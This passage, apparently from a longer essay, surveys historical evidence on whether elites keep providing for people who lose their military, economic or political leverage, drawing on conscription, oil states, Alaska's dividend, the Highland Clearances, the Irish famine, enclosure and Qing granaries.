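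Governments can't easily repress people whom they need to fight for them. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied when that need was greatest, using data on thirteen great powers at war between 1600 and 2000. Before the railway, an army had to feed itself largely from the land it marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways could carry enough food and ammunition to supply an army of that size.

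The researchers compared mobilisation before and after 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war. The share of the population under arms was about two percentage points higher afterwards. It had averaged 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth century, so the rate more than doubled. After 1970, when cruise missiles were making precise long-range strikes possible, mobilisation returned to roughly its level before 1859. The French Revolution, which scholars often credit with creating the mass army, made no clear difference to mobilisation across the great powers.

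The link with railways is fairly convincing, because countries with more track mobilised more people. Governments that expected war usually took control of existing railways, but few built more track, so war plans alone are unlikely to explain the link. The link with missiles is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and nuclear weapons had already changed how they prepared for war.

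Mass armies also drew men from higher up the social scale. In most of Europe, well-off families could avoid service or pay for a substitute until late in the nineteenth century. Austria ended such exemptions in 1868 and Russia in 1874.

Two of the researchers, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, also studied taxes on the rich, most fully in their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016). The top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1914 to 77 per cent in 1918 in the United States, and from about 8 per cent to more than 50 per cent in Britain. Top rates rose much less in countries that stayed out of the war, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. Comparing the changes in the two groups controls for lasting differences between countries and for anything that affected all of them equally, such as the general spread of socialist ideas.

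In a 2012 article on inheritance taxes in 19 countries, Scheve and Stasavage used the same kind of comparison to separate the effects of mass mobilisation and extending the vote. They found strong evidence that mobilisation raised taxes on large inheritances, but little evidence that extending the vote did. These findings fit poorly with models in which poor people tax the rich as soon as they can vote.

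Scheve and Stasavage argue that taxes on the rich rose because people thought it unfair that the state was forcing young men to risk their lives while owners of capital stayed at home and often profited from the war. Labour leaders in Britain called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men, and the argument persuaded people well outside the labour movement. If this explanation is right, beliefs about what the rich owed changed policy at great cost to them. But the argument depended on the sacrifice ordinary people were making, and it would be much less persuasive on behalf of people the state did not need. Governments also had practical reasons to keep soldiers and munitions workers content, especially after mutinies in the French army in 1917, and the tax records cannot show how much of the increases was due to these reasons and how much to beliefs about fairness.

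The evidence is less clear on whether soldiers won the vote. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, found that conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. Przeworski found that the size of the armed forces never mattered. Both could be right if rulers make concessions because they urgently need men to fight, not because they have large armies.

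### What happened after conscription ended

If governments built welfare states mainly to get willing soldiers, those welfare states should have shrunk once governments needed fewer soldiers. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. France phased out conscription between 1996 and 2001, and Germany suspended it in 2011.

None of these countries dismantled its welfare state. French public social spending was about 28 per cent of national income in 2000 and 31 per cent in 2019, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Germany it stayed at about a quarter between 2011 and 2019. Iceland, which has no army, also has a generous welfare state.

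However, total spending can rise even when governments cut benefits, because there may be more pensioners or more people out of work. The sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme (2003) measured how much of a worker's lost wage the state replaced during illness, injury or unemployment in 18 countries from 1975 to 1995. They found large cuts in several countries, with some of the deepest in Britain. Governments have generally found pensions harder to cut, perhaps because nearly every voter expects to draw one.

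Taxes on the rich fell much further. The top rate of income tax in the United States dropped from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, and Britain's dropped from 83 per cent in 1978 to 40 per cent in 1988. Scheve and Stasavage argue that without a mass war, supporters of high taxes had lost their best argument. The end of the draft cannot be the whole explanation, because Sweden cut its top rates sharply in 1991 and Germany did so in the early 2000s, when both countries still had conscription.

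The comparison suggests that welfare states can survive when citizens lose one kind of leverage. It provides little evidence about what happens when they lose every kind, because the men whom governments stopped drafting still worked, paid taxes and voted.

### Whether oil makes rulers less accountable

Oil can weaken several kinds of leverage that people have over their government. A government with enough oil income has little need to tax its people, and it can hire foreigners to run the wells and even to guard the palace. Some writers therefore compare oil income with the income that governments might one day get from AI.

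In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he calculated that oil states were about 50 per cent more likely than other states to be autocratic.

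Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil states might have been autocratic anyway. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. A badly run autocracy may also depend on oil because it has developed no other industry. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no such effect, and in some tests countries became more democratic.

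Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil had given most governments much less money before the 1970s, because foreign companies kept a large share of the profits. Many governments then took over the industry. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely after about 1980.

This reply makes sense, because oil can free a ruler from depending on his people only if the money reaches him. But it narrows the evidence to a few decades. Many of the oil-rich autocracies are Gulf monarchies, which share a region, a religion and foreign military protection as well as oil, so it's hard to isolate the effect of oil.

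Both sides measured democracy, which is different from sharing. An oil-rich ruler who allows no opposition can still give his subjects a comfortable life.

### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates pay no income tax. They receive free schooling and health care, help with housing and, in many cases, a well-paid government job. Their rulers could produce oil with very little help from them. A ruler who, like Olson's bandit, spent money on people only to increase his revenue would be much less generous.

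One likely reason is that citizens could still revolt. During the Arab uprisings of early 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and benefits, including 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Kuwait promised every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food. Fear is a less certain explanation there, because Kuwait presented this as a gift for national anniversaries and announced it before the protests had reached the Gulf. Gulf rulers are also tied to many citizens by tribe, marriage and old alliances, and they may feel the strongest duty towards people they regard as their own. With so much oil for so few citizens, even rulers with a weak sense of duty could provide a lot.

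Foreigners make up about nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They build the towers, drive the taxis and look after the children, but they receive far less than citizens do. Migrants are less protected than the citizens they work for, despite producing more, because employers can replace them with people from much poorer countries and the government can deport workers who strike. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, migrants' right to stay depends on their employer. Until recent reforms, many needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. The Gulf economies need migrants as a group, but migrants have few safe ways of acting together.

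Some improvements came through allies with leverage. In 2014, while Qatar was preparing to host the 2022 football World Cup, union delegates filed a complaint against it at the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Qatar later allowed most workers to change jobs without their employer's permission, and in 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275. In 2018 the Philippines stopped sending workers to Kuwait after a Filipina maid was murdered. It lifted the ban when Kuwait agreed to terms that included barring employers from keeping workers' passports.

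Equatorial Guinea shows that a ruler with oil may neglect his citizens. Teodoro Obiang has been president since he seized power in 1979. Oil production grew rapidly in the 1990s and made the country, on paper, one of the richest in Africa. In *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017), Human Rights Watch described how the government spent oil money heavily on construction projects, some of which enriched senior officials, while it neglected schools and clinics. In the same year, a French court convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of laundering stolen public money through luxury purchases in France.

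The country's offshore oil industry needs few local workers, and Moroccan soldiers guarded the president for many years. Obiang's predecessor had also killed or driven out a large part of the population, which left few organised groups that could press for a share of the oil wealth. Gulf citizens have less formal power than voters in a democracy, but their families and tribes have always been able to cause their rulers trouble. That may explain much of the difference, although Qatar and Kuwait also have far more oil or gas per citizen.

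### Norway and Alaska

Norway discovered a major oil field in 1969, when it already had free elections, independent courts and strong unions. Its parliament kept most of the profits for the state. Since 1996 the government has put surplus oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and it normally spends only the expected return, which it now puts at about 3 per cent a year. Norwegians pay high taxes on their wages and purchases, so the government still depends on them.

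Immigrants who live and work legally in Norway generally belong to the same national insurance scheme as citizens. This is very different from the Gulf, but these workers also have some bargaining power, because they can join unions and vote in local elections once they have lived there long enough. Norway also gives about 1 per cent of its national income in foreign aid. Most recipients have no leverage over Norwegian politicians, so aid is better evidence of duty than spending at home. It is generous by international standards, but far less than Norway spends on its own residents.

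Alaska pays part of its oil wealth directly to its people. Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, and since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has been eligible for a yearly dividend. Recipients don't have to work, pay tax or prove that they are poor to qualify, and those with no bargaining power get the same amount as everyone else.

For more than thirty years, the state usually paid what a formula based on the fund's earnings required. Then oil prices fell, leaving the state with a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which reduced it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that the legislature had to approve the money annually, regardless of the formula. In 2018 lawmakers began using the fund's earnings to pay for ordinary government as well, so money spent on the dividend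 is now unavailable for schools and roads.

The amount has since depended on oil prices and politics. It rose to $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive and an election was weeks away. In 2025 it was $1,000, although the old formula would have produced well over $3,000. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought about three times as much.

Alaskans had shown that they valued the dividend in a 1999 advisory vote, when 83 per cent opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. Politicians could also have introduced a state income tax, which Alaska does not have. The state's House of Representatives passed one in 2017, but the Senate rejected it. An income tax would have taken most from high earners, while cutting the dividend takes the largest share of income from the poorest because it is an equal payment, as economists at the University of Alaska Anchorage had warned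 in 2016.

Alaska's oil dividend has survived because almost every voter receives it. But the state still cut it, even though the people who needed it most could vote, because wealthier Alaskans had other priorities and could pursue them through the same political system.

### Whether rights last after leverage is gone

Each of these studies measures the effect of a change in one kind of leverage while most others stay the same. English voters reacted to riots by labourers whom farmers still needed at harvest. Governments that ended conscription still needed workers and taxpayers. The results can show that riots or mobilisation changed what elites did, but not how much people would keep if they lost all leverage.

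Whether the duties of elites can protect people who have no bargaining power depends largely on whether institutions outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway gives some reason for optimism, because its democracy survived the arrival of oil wealth. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their institutions did not have to survive without that support. In Russia, the allocation of zemstvo seats lasted 26 years, until the government reduced the peasants' share in 1890 through a national law on which they had no vote.

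Kuwait is a closer test of what elections can do when the government hardly needs its people's taxes or labour. Oil pays for most government spending and foreigners do most private-sector work, but the country has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb compares Kuwait with the United Arab Emirates, where elected politicians have almost no power. He argues that Kuwait's parliament forced the government to put ordinary citizens' interests, especially their public-sector jobs and salaries, ahead of those of the ruling family and big business.

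Kuwait's parliament has never protected everyone who lives there. Roughly 100,000 stateless people, many from families that have been in the country for generations, have no vote and get few of the benefits that citizens receive. The parliament also could not stop emirs from suspending it from 1976 to 1981, from 1986 to 1992, and again in May 2024 for up to four years. After the 2024 suspension, the government stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, including many women who had gained it by marriage.

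## Historical cases in which people lost their usefulness to those in power

A few groups have lost far more leverage than citizens did when conscription ended, sometimes within a generation, while elites still said they had a duty to look after them.

### The Scottish Highlands

Highlanders in the early eighteenth century expected a chief to protect his clan and give its members land. In return they paid rent, often in cattle or grain, and fought for the chief when he called on them. They believed a custom called *dùthchas* gave them a permanent right to live on the clan's territory, although Scottish law never recognised that right.

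Some chiefs took this duty seriously. A history on Electric Scotland, based on the papers of the MacLeods of Dunvegan in Skye, describes how the family's chiefs chartered ships to bring in food after bad harvests and paid pensions to people who would otherwise have been destitute. In 1777, when the chief was close to financial ruin, thirty-six of his tenants volunteered to pay 7.5 per cent more rent for three years. They were mostly tacksmen, larger leaseholders who were often the chief's relations, so their offer is little evidence of what poorer people thought of him.

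The clansmen had leverage because they were valuable as fighters. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Book III, Chapter 4, Adam Smith gives the example of Donald Cameron of Lochiel. His rents never exceeded £500 a year, but he took 800 men into the Jacobite rising of 1745, an attempt to restore the Stuart kings. Smith thought that great landowners had once fed so many people because they had no other use for their surplus food. When merchants offered them luxuries, they could spend everything on themselves, so they dismissed their retainers and then removed the "unnecessary mouths" among their tenants.

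The government's army defeated the Jacobites at Culloden in April 1746. Parliament then disarmed the Highlanders and abolished the chiefs' private courts. Samuel Johnson, who toured the Hebrides in 1773, thought the chiefs were turning from "patriarchal rulers to rapacious landlords". He wrote that they expected more rent as they received less homage.

But Culloden doesn't explain the timing very well. The historian Tom Devine (1987) points out that major changes in landholding began about two decades after the battle, and he gives more weight to the growing demand for Highland goods in the south. Some landlords had started before the battle. In *The Highland Clearances*, Ewen Cameron (2015) describes how the Duke of Argyll began letting land on Mull and Tiree to the highest bidder in 1737, instead of granting it for loyalty and military service.

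For several decades tenants remained useful in other ways. Between 1756 and 1815 the British army recruited nearly 75,000 Highlanders, and landlords filled regiments by promising land to the men who joined. On the west coast and in the islands, landlords also needed people to gather and burn seaweed for kelp, an alkali used to make soap and glass. By 1815 this work employed 25,000 to 30,000 people.

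Landlords therefore wanted to keep their tenants, but not necessarily on the same land or on good terms. They moved many families from inland valleys to crofts, small coastal holdings that could not support a household without other work. When tenants began leaving for North America, landlords lobbied for a law, passed in 1803, that made the voyage more expensive. Cameron says they disguised their motives as concern for conditions on the ships. Their usefulness gave tenants some protection against expulsion, but also gave landlords a reason to stop them from leaving.

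Sheep were more profitable than tenants in much of the interior of the Scottish Highlands. On the Glengarry estate, rents rose from £732 in 1768 to £4,184 in 1802 as the owner brought in sheep and removed people. The number of sheep in the county of Sutherland grew from about 15,000 in 1811 to 130,000 in 1820. Farmers reckoned on one shepherd for every 600 sheep, so the county's sheep needed fewer than 220. Between about 1807 and 1821, the Sutherland estate moved between 8,000 and 10,000 people, most of them to the coast.

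James Loch, the estate's agent, defended these evictions as a kindness. In *Mr. James Loch on Sutherland Improvements*, an extract from his 1820 book, he argued that the mountains were "unfit for the habitation of man" and that people would be safer from famine living by fishing. He pointed out that in the hungry season of 1816–17 the landlord had sent nearly £9,000 worth of meal and lent more than £3,000 to people who owned cattle. Loch also described an earlier clearance on the border between England and Scotland. When the union of the two crowns ended the fighting there, the border people became "a burden to the proprietor", and landowners replaced them with sheep.

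Loch was answering critics, and he left out a good deal. In 1819 the estate's men burned houses so that families could not return to them, and the minister of Kildonan had already warned that people from the hills could not make a living on the coast. The estate did resettle about seven in ten of the families it removed that year, while some neighbouring landlords evicted tenants without offering them anything. The Countess of Sutherland seems to have believed that her plans would help her tenants, and their resistance astonished her. Her sense of duty affected where the tenants went, but they still had no right to refuse.

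Tenants' remaining usefulness declined quickly after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. The army needed fewer recruits, and the price of kelp fell from about £10 a ton in 1810 to less than £4 in 1828. Parliament repealed the restrictions on emigrant ships in 1827, and landlords who had once tried to stop people leaving began to encourage them to go.

The harshest evictions came after potato blight reached the Highlands in 1846. A new poor law had made landlords fear that they would have to support the hungry indefinitely. Over the next ten years they paid for about 10,000 people to go to Canada, and an emigration society helped another 5,000 reach Australia. Many had no real choice, because their landlord would evict them even if they refused the passage. One of the worst offenders was Colonel John Gordon of Cluny, who removed over 2,900 people from his land on Uist and Barra, according to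 the Press and Journal's *Study reveals extent of links between slave money and Highland estates*.

Some landlords behaved differently. Johnson reported that only one man had emigrated from Raasay and that nobody wished to leave Coll, which he credited to lairds with "more prudence and less rapacity". During the famine, Norman MacLeod of MacLeod's heavy spending on relief helped to ruin him. Expensive work on his castle and failed farming ventures also contributed, according to a family history published by Clan MacLeod. Walter Frederick Campbell, who owned most of Islay, also helped his tenants and then went bankrupt.

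Such generosity was hard to sustain. When a landlord went bankrupt, administrators ran the estate for his creditors and had no legal duty to consider the tenants. The MacLeods of Raasay, whom Johnson had admired, lost their island to debt in the 1840s. It passed to George Rainy, a merchant who had grown rich from Caribbean slavery, and about 500 people had left the island within a few years.

Raasay suggests a different explanation for the clearances, which is that landowners who felt the old duty sold their land to people who didn't. By the end of the 1850s, more than two-thirds of Highland estates had changed hands. *Plantation slavery and landownership in the west Highlands and Islands* (MacKinnon and Mackillop, 2020) found that people who had profited from slavery, directly or through their families, bought at least a third of the land in that region. According to the Press and Journal,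 these buyers cleared at least 5,000 people.

New owners probably made the later clearances worse, but hereditary landlords had begun the evictions. The Sutherland estate belonged to the same family throughout, and the chief of Glengarry evicted tenants while presenting himself as the last true Highland chief. Debt also led some of these families to evict people and later to sell their land.

Poverty is another possible cause. Devine stresses that the Highlands were poor long before the clearances and that the population kept growing while kelp and fishing declined. Eric Richards, a leading historian of the subject, called the clearances the most painful of many attempted "solutions" to the problem of supporting people on infertile land (quoted in *Cruelty, Grievance, Denial*, Dublin Review of Books, 2007). Many Highlanders would probably have had to leave even if every landlord had been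 kind.

A comparison within the Highlands helps to separate the effects of poverty from those of lost usefulness. In the south and east, landlords also broke up the old farms, but the new ones grew crops as well as raising animals and needed labourers. Devine found that many people who lost land there got work or a croft nearby, and that the clearances did less harm than in the west. One would expect this if people's treatment depended on whether landlords needed them. But the south and east also had better soil and easier access to jobs in Lowland towns.

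Crofters gained secure rights only in the 1880s, when they had regained some leverage. On Skye they occupied grazing land and fought the police, which led the government to send a gunboat. They voted in large numbers for the first time in 1885 and replaced most of the landlords who had represented the Highlands in Parliament. In June 1886 Parliament gave crofters security of tenure. Cameron doubts that the new members had much influence on the law, which a Liberal government modelled on concessions it had already made to Irish tenants. Devine also credits growing public sympathy. The law did nothing for the families who had already gone, and it gave no security to cottars, who lived on the land without a holding of their own.

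### The Native nations of the Great Lakes

The French governors of Canada called themselves the fathers of the Native nations around the Great Lakes. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how differently the two sides understood this. The French thought children should obey their father, while the Odawa, Potawatomi and other Algonquian-speaking peoples expected a father to give generously and settle quarrels, but not to command. For much of the time the French had to act as the Algonquian kind of father, giving gifts and compensating families when somebody was killed.

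The French did so because they needed allies. In the 1750s there were perhaps 60,000 French colonists in Canada and more than a million people in the British colonies to the south. The nations could fight for the French, stay out of a war or trade with the British instead. They also supplied the furs that the colony's trade depended on.

After Britain conquered Canada from France in 1760, Native nations could no longer play the two empires against each other. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut back gifts and restricted supplies of gunpowder, which the nations needed for hunting. In 1763 an alliance of nations began what became known as Pontiac's War and captured eight British forts. British officials then returned to diplomacy and gifts. They also barred colonists from settling west of the Appalachians, although they had been considering such a boundary before the war.

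Amherst was under pressure to save money after a long and expensive war, so he might have cut the gifts anyway. But he chose to cut them when the French could no longer offer the nations more. The nations recovered some of their position by fighting, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's models of revolt would predict.

Native nations in the Ohio region gained another opportunity to bargain when the American colonies became independent. Britain gave the United States sovereignty over the region in 1783 without consulting its Native allies, but it kept several forts there and continued to supply those allies. In 1791 a Native confederacy killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle. Three years later American troops defeated the confederacy at Fallen Timbers, and the commander of a nearby British fort refused to let the retreating warriors in. His government did not want another war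 with the United States. In the treaty that followed, the nations gave up most of what is now Ohio in return for goods and yearly payments.

The United States also professed a duty towards Native peoples. In the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, Congress promised to treat them with "the utmost good faith" and never to take their land without consent. President Thomas Jefferson was more candid in an 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory. He wrote that the nations must see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them", and that American generosity came purely from humanity. In Jefferson's account, the nations were close to the position of Hume's weak creatures, who could rely only on kindness. In the same letter, he recommended letting Native leaders run up debts at government trading posts so that they would have to sell land.

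The War of 1812 between Britain and the United States briefly made the nations valuable again. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh brought many warriors to the British side, and American troops killed him in 1813. At the peace talks the following year, British negotiators demanded a protected Native territory, then dropped the demand. The treaty required the United States to restore the rights the nations had held in 1811, but Britain did nothing effective to enforce this.

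In 1817 and 1818 American officials obtained most of the remaining Native land in Ohio and a large part of central Indiana. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, with a vote of 102 to 97 in the House of Representatives. President Andrew Jackson called removal a "benevolent policy". In 1838 an armed militia marched about 850 Potawatomi from Indiana to what is now Kansas. More than forty died on the way, most of them children. Britain kept giving presents to its former Native allies for some years, but ended the practice in Canada by the late 1850s.

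The growth of the settler population may explain removal better than the end of imperial rivalry. Ohio had about 45,000 American inhabitants in 1800, 230,000 in 1810 and 580,000 in 1820. Even with a European ally, Native nations would have struggled to hold good farmland against so many people. Many Ojibwe communities farther north also lost their British ally, but they managed to stay in Michigan, Wisconsin and Minnesota, where the soil was poorer and fewer settlers wanted it.

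In 1850 U.S. officials tried to draw the Ojibwe out of Wisconsin and Michigan by moving their yearly treaty payments to Sandy Lake in Minnesota. The payments were late and the food was bad. About 400 people died there or on the winter journey home. Some settlers and missionaries petitioned to let the Ojibwe stay, and an 1854 treaty gave them permanent reservations.

Settler numbers and lost alliances probably combined to bring about the removal of Native people. Demand for land gave the United States a motive, and the end of British support made removal easier. Where the motive was weak, losing an ally did less damage. But settler numbers do not explain why Amherst cut the gifts in the early 1760s, when very few settlers lived around the Great Lakes.

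### The Irish Famine

In 1838 Thomas Drummond, a senior official in Dublin, told the landowners of Tipperary that property had its duties as well as its rights. Most politicians in London would have agreed. When the potato crop failed in the 1840s, many of them concluded that feeding the Irish poor was mainly the duty of Irish landlords.

The people in Ireland most at risk had never had much leverage. About three million of the country's eight million people lived largely on potatoes, many of them labourers or tenants of tiny plots. Landlords had wanted their rent and labour while grain prices were high, but prices fell after 1815 and cattle became more attractive. Ireland sent 105 members to Parliament, but few poor men could vote for them. Ireland supplied more than two-fifths of the British army's ordinary soldiers in 1830, but this gave the poor little influence because hungry men were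 easy to recruit.

Blight destroyed a large part of Ireland's potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. Tenants who had been a source of income for landlords could no longer pay rent and became an expense under the poor law. Ireland also lacked an organised movement that could exploit the crisis. A small nationalist rising in July 1848 ended after a skirmish around a farmhouse and made British opinion less sympathetic.

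The British government provided relief during the Irish famine. Sir Robert Peel's ministry bought maize from America in the first winter. Lord John Russell's ministry took office in 1846 and relied on public works, which employed more than 700,000 people by March 1847. Many of these workers were too weak to build roads and earned too little to buy food at famine prices. The government then set up soup kitchens, which were feeding about three million people a day by July. They cost less than the public works and probably saved a great many lives.

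Ministers had always intended the kitchens to be temporary. They closed them that autumn and made the Irish poor law responsible for relief. Local property taxes paid for this relief, so the poorest districts, where need was greatest, had the least money to provide it. A clause in the new law denied relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, which forced many families to choose between food and their land.

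Irish landlords owed the whole of the tax for poor relief on their smallest holdings, so they could save money by evicting the people who lived there. The police recorded the permanent eviction of almost 250,000 people between 1849 and 1854. When several western districts ran out of money, Parliament charged the shortfall to the rest of Ireland instead of to Britain. Edward Twisleton, who ran the Irish poor law, resigned in protest in 1849.

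About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, most of them from disease, and at least another million emigrated. Historians put the British Treasury's spending on relief at between £7 million and £10 million, depending largely on how they count loans that it later cancelled. In the 1830s Parliament had voted £20 million to compensate slave owners for the abolition of slavery in the British Empire. In the 1850s Britain spent about £70 million on the Crimean War. Britain could clearly have borrowed more for Ireland if ministers and voters had thought the cause important enough.

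Historians have argued over whether ideology or indifference did more to limit relief during the Irish famine. Peter Gray's *Famine, Land and Politics* (1999) emphasises a group of ministers and officials who saw the blight as a chance, sent by God, to reform Ireland. They believed free food would encourage idleness, and that making landlords pay would force them to improve their estates. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official in charge of relief, held this view, but he worked extremely long hours on the crisis and was not indifferent in any ordinary sense. If Gray is right, some of the people who withheld food believed they were doing their duty.

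Indifference seems more important outside the government. An elite can abandon people without holding a cruel doctrine if it grows tired of helping them. Early in 1847, clergy read out a royal letter in churches appealing for donations, which raised about £170,000. A second appeal that autumn raised about £30,000. By then Britain was in a financial crisis, and many people had come to think that the Irish were ungrateful or that their landlords should pay.

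The blight that first struck Ireland in 1845 reached the Highlands in 1846, and Trevelyan oversaw relief there too, but far fewer people died. Officials threatened to recover the cost of relief from landlords who did not feed their tenants, and charities responded quickly. But fewer than 200,000 Highlanders were at serious risk, compared with millions in Ireland. Since the official doctrine was much the same, the cost of saving people probably made a large difference. Elites' sense of duty was strong enough to support adequate relief in the Highlands, but too weak or too easily discouraged to do so on the scale Ireland needed.

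The best defence of the British government's response to the Irish famine is that no Victorian state could have prevented most of the deaths. The blight was new and returned in several years, and typhus and other fevers killed people whom food alone could not save. This defence may well hold for the winter of 1846–47. It is weaker for what happened later, because the government had managed to feed three million people through soup kitchens and then closed them.

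### Enclosure in England

Between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, Parliament passed several thousand acts to enclose common fields and pastures, covering about a fifth of England. Large landowners often described themselves as guardians of the village poor, but an act mainly needed the support of those who owned most of the land, however few they were. Many cottagers had grazed animals or gathered fuel on the commons by custom, and they received little or nothing for the loss if that custom had no legal standing.

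Unlike the Highland tenants, most people who lost common rights through enclosure remained useful as farm workers, but they had less leverage because they depended more on wages. Someone with a cow on the common could turn down badly paid work more easily than someone who had only a wage. Some supporters of enclosure said openly that this was why it would make labourers more dependable.

J. L. and Barbara Hammond argued in *The Village Labourer* (1911) that enclosure had robbed the poor. The economic historian J. D. Chambers replied in 1953 that population had grown in enclosed villages as well as open ones, and that the new farms needed plenty of labour for hedging, draining and growing crops. Later work supported part of the Hammonds' case. In *Commoners* (1993), J. M. Neeson found that many small landholders in Northamptonshire lost their land around the time of enclosure. Jane Humphries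 showed that the loss of grazing especially hurt women and children, who had done much of the work of keeping a cow. Keeping one could be worth as much as half a labourer's wages.

Defenders of enclosure also point out that more productive farms helped to feed the growing towns, and that the descendants of the people who lost their commons eventually became far richer than their ancestors. How much enclosure contributed is uncertain. Robert Allen's *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992) argues that enclosure raised rents much more than output, so much of the landlords' gain came from farmers.

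Even if enclosure helped their descendants, most of the dispossessed did not live to benefit. Charles Feinstein estimated in 1998 that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, so a labourer who lost his grazing in 1790 would have died before wages rose much. His grandchildren gained because industry needed workers, and because those workers could form unions and, later, vote. The long-run defence of enclosure therefore offers little reassurance to people whose descendants would have no leverage either.

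### How much bad outcomes can prove

These cases are well known partly because they ended badly. Historians write less about a landlord who kept his tenants than about one who burned their houses. In "How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get" (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes explained that researchers who study only countries where something happened cannot tell whether its supposed cause was also present in countries where it did not happen.

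Four disasters cannot show how often duty fails to protect groups that have lost their leverage. If elites had protected eighty of a hundred such groups, a historian who chose four cases from the other twenty would find that duty had failed every time. She would find the same if elites had protected only twenty and she again chose from those they abandoned. A fair estimate would also need cases that ended better.

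These cases can still disprove the stronger claim that a sincere and widely shared sense of duty is always enough to protect people, because one clear failure refutes it. In the Highlands, the custom was old and some chiefs honoured it until they were bankrupt, but it still failed to protect people.

Comparing periods within each case is more informative than looking at the final outcomes. Landlords tried to keep Highland tenants while kelp was profitable and paid them to leave after its price collapsed. Amherst cut gifts when the French had gone, and his successors restored them after a war. In both cases, the same sort of elite treated the same people differently when those people's usefulness or ability to fight changed. Historians chose which regions to study, but they did not select these changes because they ended badly.

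In all four cases, protecting people would have required the elite to give up something it valued, such as higher rents, farmland or tax revenue. None involves an elite so rich that it could have protected everyone and hardly noticed the expense, which limits what we can infer from them. The Sutherland family came closest, because the Countess's husband inherited one of Britain's largest fortunes in 1803. That money paid for roads, harbours and new villages, and it also allowed the estate to carry out its clearances on such a large scale.

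## Historical cases in which help reached people with little leverage

Elites have sometimes helped people who could do very little for them or to them. These cases can show whether those people had leverage that is easy to overlook, or allies who used leverage on their behalf, but like the disasters, they can't show how often duty protects people.

### Grain stores and poor relief

In 1743 drought ruined the harvest in Zhili, the province around Beijing. Pierre-Étienne Will's *Bureaucracy and Famine in Eighteenth-Century China* describes how officials went from village to village, listed the households in need, and gave them grain and money for months. They fed well over a million people. Children received half the adult ration.

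The Qing dynasty could do this because it stored so much grain. Each county was supposed to keep an "ever-normal" granary. Officials bought grain after the harvest, when it was cheap, and sold about three-tenths of the stock in spring, when it was expensive. This steadied prices and replaced old grain with new, and in a bad year officials could lend the grain or give it away. By the late eighteenth century the granaries held more than 40 million *shi*, or about 14 litres for each person in the empire. That would have fed everyone for three or four weeks, or a single province for much longer.

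Oi, Perdue and colleagues (1991), in *Nourish the People*, attribute the granary system both to Confucian ideas of good government, which owed much to Mencius, and to "urgent practical needs", one of which was order. Wang, Miao and He (2015), in *Did Civilian Granaries Affect Social Stability?*, studied 17 provinces between 1817 and 1856 and concluded that the granaries reduced unrest, so even an emperor who cared only about his throne had a reason to fill them. Reserves per person also tended to be larger in frontier provinces, where the state kept troops, although grain merchants were scarcer there, which could also explain the larger reserves.

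The granaries decayed as the state ran short of money, and rebels destroyed many of them in the 1850s and 1860s. When drought struck northern China again in 1876, the dynasty no longer had the grain it needed, and at least nine million people died. It still professed the same duty, and it had strong reason to fear revolt after the Taiping rebels nearly overthrew it, but neither duty nor fear had kept the granaries full.

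England's Poor Law relied less on the conscience of rulers. Acts of 1598 and 1601 required every parish to appoint overseers, who collected the poor rate and spent it on people who could not support themselves. Fear of unrest probably influenced the timing. The harvest had failed repeatedly in the 1590s, and in November 1596 a carpenter named Bartholomew Steer tried to start a rising against landlords in Oxfordshire. Only a few men joined him, but the government was alarmed enough to have suspects tortured. Parliament passed the first of the two acts just over a year later.

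In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, payments made under threat stop when the threat ends. But after the danger passed, English parishes kept the tax and went on supporting widows, orphans and old people for more than two centuries. The law helps to explain this, because a poor person whom overseers refused relief could complain to a magistrate, who could order them to pay. The magistrate lost little by agreeing, since he usually paid only part of the cost. In 1834 Parliament took most of this power away from magistrates and gave control of relief to boards elected mainly by the people who paid for it. Spending then fell steeply, as one would expect if magistrates had been important allies of the poor, though Parliament made relief harsher at the same time.

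Even before 1834, the poor had to please the people who decided their cases. Steve Hindle's *On the Parish?* (2004) describes how overseers judged applicants' behaviour as well as their need. From 1697 the law required recipients to wear a badge marked with a P. They were much safer than beggars, but they could hardly have looked the overseer in the eye, which Pettit's test of freedom requires.

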